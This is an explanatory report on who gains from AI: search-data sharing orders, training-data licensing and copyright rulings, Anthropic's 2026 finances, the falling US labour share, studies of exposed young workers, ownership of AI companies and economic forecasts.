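In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share part of this data with qualified competitors. They can get some of the information in Google's index of web pages, as well as data on what users searched for and clicked on. Mehta rejected the government's requests that Google also share its advertising data and sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the sharing.

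Privacy may limit how much the order helps. An unusual query can identify the person who typed it, so Google has to remove or disguise many of the records that rivals lack. Europe's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share anonymised search data, but DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, complained in 2024 that the data left out about 99% of queries. Neither the order nor the Act requires Google to pay the people whose searches produced the data, whereas they would be paid under the consumer ownership that Jones and Tonetti modelled.

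### Paying for training data

Some owners of archives have sold access to developers. Reddit, a discussion site, disclosed before its 2024 stock-market listing that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. The Wall Street Journal reported that News Corp's licence to OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. These sums are modest for a frontier developer. Reddit's $203 million would pay for about four days of compute at the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026.

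In the United States, whether developers must pay at all depends on fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. Two California judges ruled in favour of AI companies in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, but he said that such copying will often be illegal.

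Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). It pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The payment covers past copying and gives Anthropic no licence for future books, so it is a poor measure of what a book is worth as training data.

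On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no right to train a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, its competitor. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it remains open whether developers may train generative AI on copyrighted work without permission. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

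If courts require developers to pay for the text they copy, authors and publishers will gain, but so may the largest developers, because they can spread a flat licence fee over more users. Publishers could avoid giving them this advantage by charging according to a developer's revenue or number of users. If courts let developers copy anything they have lawfully bought without paying more, new developers will find it easier to start, but authors will get only the price of one copy from each developer.

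## Who has received the income so far

Licence fees for training data are a tiny part of the money moving through the AI industry. Customers pay developers, developers pay cloud companies for computing power, and cloud companies pay for chips, buildings and electricity. So far the chip makers and cloud companies have made large profits, while the leading independent developers have mostly lost money.

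### From customers to chip makers

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million, compared with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

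Between those two quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and expenses by $6.9 billion. The expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Even without those charges, expenses rose by about 91 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

Computing power was Anthropic's largest cost. Epoch AI estimates it at almost $10 billion for the quarter, which is nearly 60 cents of every dollar that customers paid. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on capacity it bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals. Short contracts also leave both sides free to renegotiate. According to the investor site inter.capital, either party can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could ask for more money if chips stayed scarce.

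Customers also gained from price cuts and discounts, which reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If Anthropic had sold the same amount without them, it would have roughly broken even.

OpenAI depended more heavily on investors in 2025. It took in about $13 billion from customers that year and reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing alone, so investors covered the difference and the rest of its costs.

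Its suppliers were already very profitable by then, as the companies' quarterly accounts show.

| Business | Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$3 |
| Amazon Web Services | July–September 2025 | $33.0 billion | $11.4 billion | $35 |
| Nvidia | August–October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $36.0 billion | $63 |

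The figures for Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia are a year older than Anthropic's, and much of what Amazon's cloud customers buy is unrelated to AI. But in the June quarter of 2026, Nvidia still received nearly $49 billion of the five largest cloud operators' spending, more than four times Anthropic's revenue that quarter.

Cloud companies' profits are less certain than Nvidia's because they depend on how long the chips stay useful, while Nvidia is paid regardless. Suppose a cloud company pays $6 billion for chips that bring in $1.5 billion a year after other costs. If it spreads the price over six years in its accounts, it reports a profit of $500 million a year. If the chips are obsolete after three years, it has actually lost $500 million in each of those years.

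### Future bills and paper gains

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate. The total excludes a further $150 to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

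Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to pay next year's bills. It expects the long-term capacity to cost less than the short-term contracts it replaces, which would raise its profits if demand keeps growing. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic will still have to pay for the capacity, so the suppliers have passed part of the risk to it.

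The company's net loss was much larger than its operating loss, at $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of this comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If someone lends a company $1 billion this way and its shares double in value, the note may be worth about $2 billion. The company then records a $1 billion loss, although it has paid out nothing, and the lender is $1 billion richer on paper.

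Anthropic's charge for such adjustments was $94 billion in nine months, nearly three times the $33.2 billion it received from customers. Investors have therefore probably gained the most from Anthropic so far, although a fall in its share price could wipe out gains they have not yet cashed in.

Employees also receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic reports an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin, before stock-based pay and the donation charges. The gap between that profit and the operating loss implies that employees received roughly $1.1 billion in stock-based pay in three months.

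### Pay and profits across the United States

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total that people, companies and governments earn from production in the country. If the share stays this low, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half.

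In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labour share at 52.7%, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Its measure covers only businesses outside farming and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay. The 49.6% figure covers the whole economy, including the rent that homeowners save by living in their own houses, and leaves out the self-employed.

The bureau first estimated that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and then revised this to 2.4%. Hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation. These two numbers explain most of the fall in the labour share, because

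labour share = real hourly pay / output per hour

as long as both use the same prices. Suppose an hour of work produced $100 of goods a year ago and the worker received $53.60. It now produces $102.40 and she receives $53.98. She gets 38 cents of the extra $2.40, and her share falls to 52.7% even though her pay has risen.

Other national figures look strong. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, and corporate profits rose by $206 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew about 1.1% in those three months. These rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter, and the rate was only 0.2% at the end of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

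Unemployment was 4.0% in November, low by historical standards, but employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, so it can stay low while hiring stalls if some people stop looking.

### Why these figures cannot isolate AI

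The US labour share began falling long before language models existed. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech that it stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information, and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, according to Scheid (2026). Most of the fall therefore probably came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions, the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad, and automation.

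The labour share has recently fallen roughly twice as fast as its yearly average since 2000. It dropped by 1.6%, or about 0.9 percentage points, in the year to the third quarter, according to the first estimate in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. AI could have contributed, but profits can also rise faster than pay for a year because of changes in prices, interest rates or tariffs.

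Developers' revenue is too small to explain much of the decline. The US economy produces about $33 trillion a year, so 1% of that is $330 billion. Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be $68 billion a year, or 0.2% of the economy, and some of that comes from abroad. A large effect would have to come from chip and equipment makers' profits, or from other businesses that use AI to produce more without raising pay.

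Building data centres can also reduce the labour share without raising anyone's profits, because gross domestic income includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which is money nobody can spend on anything else. If businesses spend an extra $200 billion a year replacing obsolete chips and total pay stays the same, the employees' share falls from about 49.9% to 49.6%.

Building data centres raises demand for electricians and builders now, even if AI later replaces office workers. It also adds to economic growth before the data centres produce anything useful. National figures combine all these effects, and there are no figures for a United States without AI to compare them with.

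Productivity growth has not clearly departed from its historical rate either. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

### More and less exposed workers

Economists can learn more by comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't. Suppose unemployment rises from 2% to 3% in the first group and from 4% to 4.5% in the second. The second group's increase suggests that the general state of the economy caused half a point of the first group's increase, and AI might have caused the other half point.

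In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured workers' exposure to AI partly by what people actually use Claude for at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. But workers aged 22 to 25 seemed to have more trouble getting into exposed occupations. They started such jobs at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, although this result was barely statistically significant.

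An earlier study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found a clearer effect in records from a large payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after controlling for firm-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. Software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

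In his July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Barr cites the Anthropic study and surveys of firms. He finds little evidence of job losses across the economy but some evidence that AI has made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. In one of the surveys, Salomé Baslandze and colleagues asked nearly 750 corporate executives about AI. Executives at large companies expected to reduce their staff somewhat, while those at small companies expected modest growth.

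These comparisons between occupations can miss harm that spreads from one to another. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer takes a job in a shop, she competes with people in an occupation that AI barely affects. Pay may then fall in both occupations, and the difference between them will understate the harm.

Even when AI helps workers, someone else may receive the gain. Barr describes an experiment in which professionals finished writing assignments in 40% less time with AI, and the quality rose by 18%. The weakest writers improved most. With the same time savings, a writer who used to produce one report an hour for $50 would need only 36 minutes. If her employer pays by the report, she can earn about $83 an hour. If it pays by the hour, she still earns $50 an hour and her employer saves $20 on each report. If many writers work faster and compete for the same customers, the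 price of a report will probably fall and the customers will gain.

### Who owns the AI companies

OpenAI published a breakdown of its ownership when it reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit foundation received 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Later fundraising has diluted these stakes. The foundation appoints the directors of the business, so its control over the business exceeds its share of the profits.

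Anthropic was valued at $965 billion by June 2026 (examined in Rolfes, 2026), so each 1% stake was worth nearly $10 billion. Court documents showed in 2025 that Google owned 14% without voting rights, though new investors have probably reduced that share. Amazon is another large owner. Both companies also sell computing power to Anthropic, so they earn money from its spending on computing as well as from increases in its value. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic stake, not far below the operating profit of its whole cloud business.

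Venture capital firms have also gained. The value of Accel's stake in Anthropic more than quadrupled within months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. These firms invest mainly for pension funds, universities, governments and rich families, so part of the gain goes to retired teachers and students as well as to the firms' partners.

Most small savers can buy a company's shares only once it lists them. In June 2026, Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that three American companies, including Anthropic, might list that year at more than $1 trillion each. By then, much of the growth in value had gone to earlier owners.

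Listing a company on the stock market also spreads its ownership unevenly, because most Americans own few shares. If AI companies paid $10 billion in dividends to US households in proportion to the public shares they now hold, the richest 1% would get $5.4 billion, or about $4,000 per household. The bottom half would get $100 million, or about $1.50 per household. Total household wealth is less concentrated, but the top 1% held 31.7% of it in late 2025, about as much as the bottom 90%, according to Fortune (2026).

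In public companies too, the people who own most of the shares often don't control the company. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but has a majority of the votes, and Google's two founders have a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but own a small part of the shares. Pension savers may receive most of the dividends from such a company but have almost no say in what it builds.

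Barr said in November that competition had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026). If that continues, small businesses could keep much of the gain from using AI. If a few developers come to dominate the market, he expects more of the income to go to their owners and managers, and the labour share to fall further.

### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, to predict growth, employment and wealth inequality. They forecast both what they expected to happen and what would happen in imagined scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

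Even in that scenario, economists expected growth of only around 3% to 4% a year in the long run. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to about 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the drop and ageing causing much of the rest. They also expected the richest tenth of households to hold about 80% of all wealth by then, compared with a little over two thirds now. If total wealth tripled by 2050, the other nine tenths would still have almost twice as much as today.

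These growth forecasts are far below the 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The economists may think weak links will hold growth back for decades. They may also have been too cautious about a scenario few of them considered likely.

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most were too low. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but even he predicted a best score of only 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath,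 a test of very hard mathematics, and models reached 94% by September.

These errors give some reason to raise forecasts of AI's abilities and sales, but they are weaker evidence about growth or wages. All the forecasts covered the same 18 months, so one unexpectedly fast period could have made nearly everyone wrong at once. A forecaster could have missed the two companies' revenue by half and still been close on US output, because $100 billion is only about 0.3% of that output.
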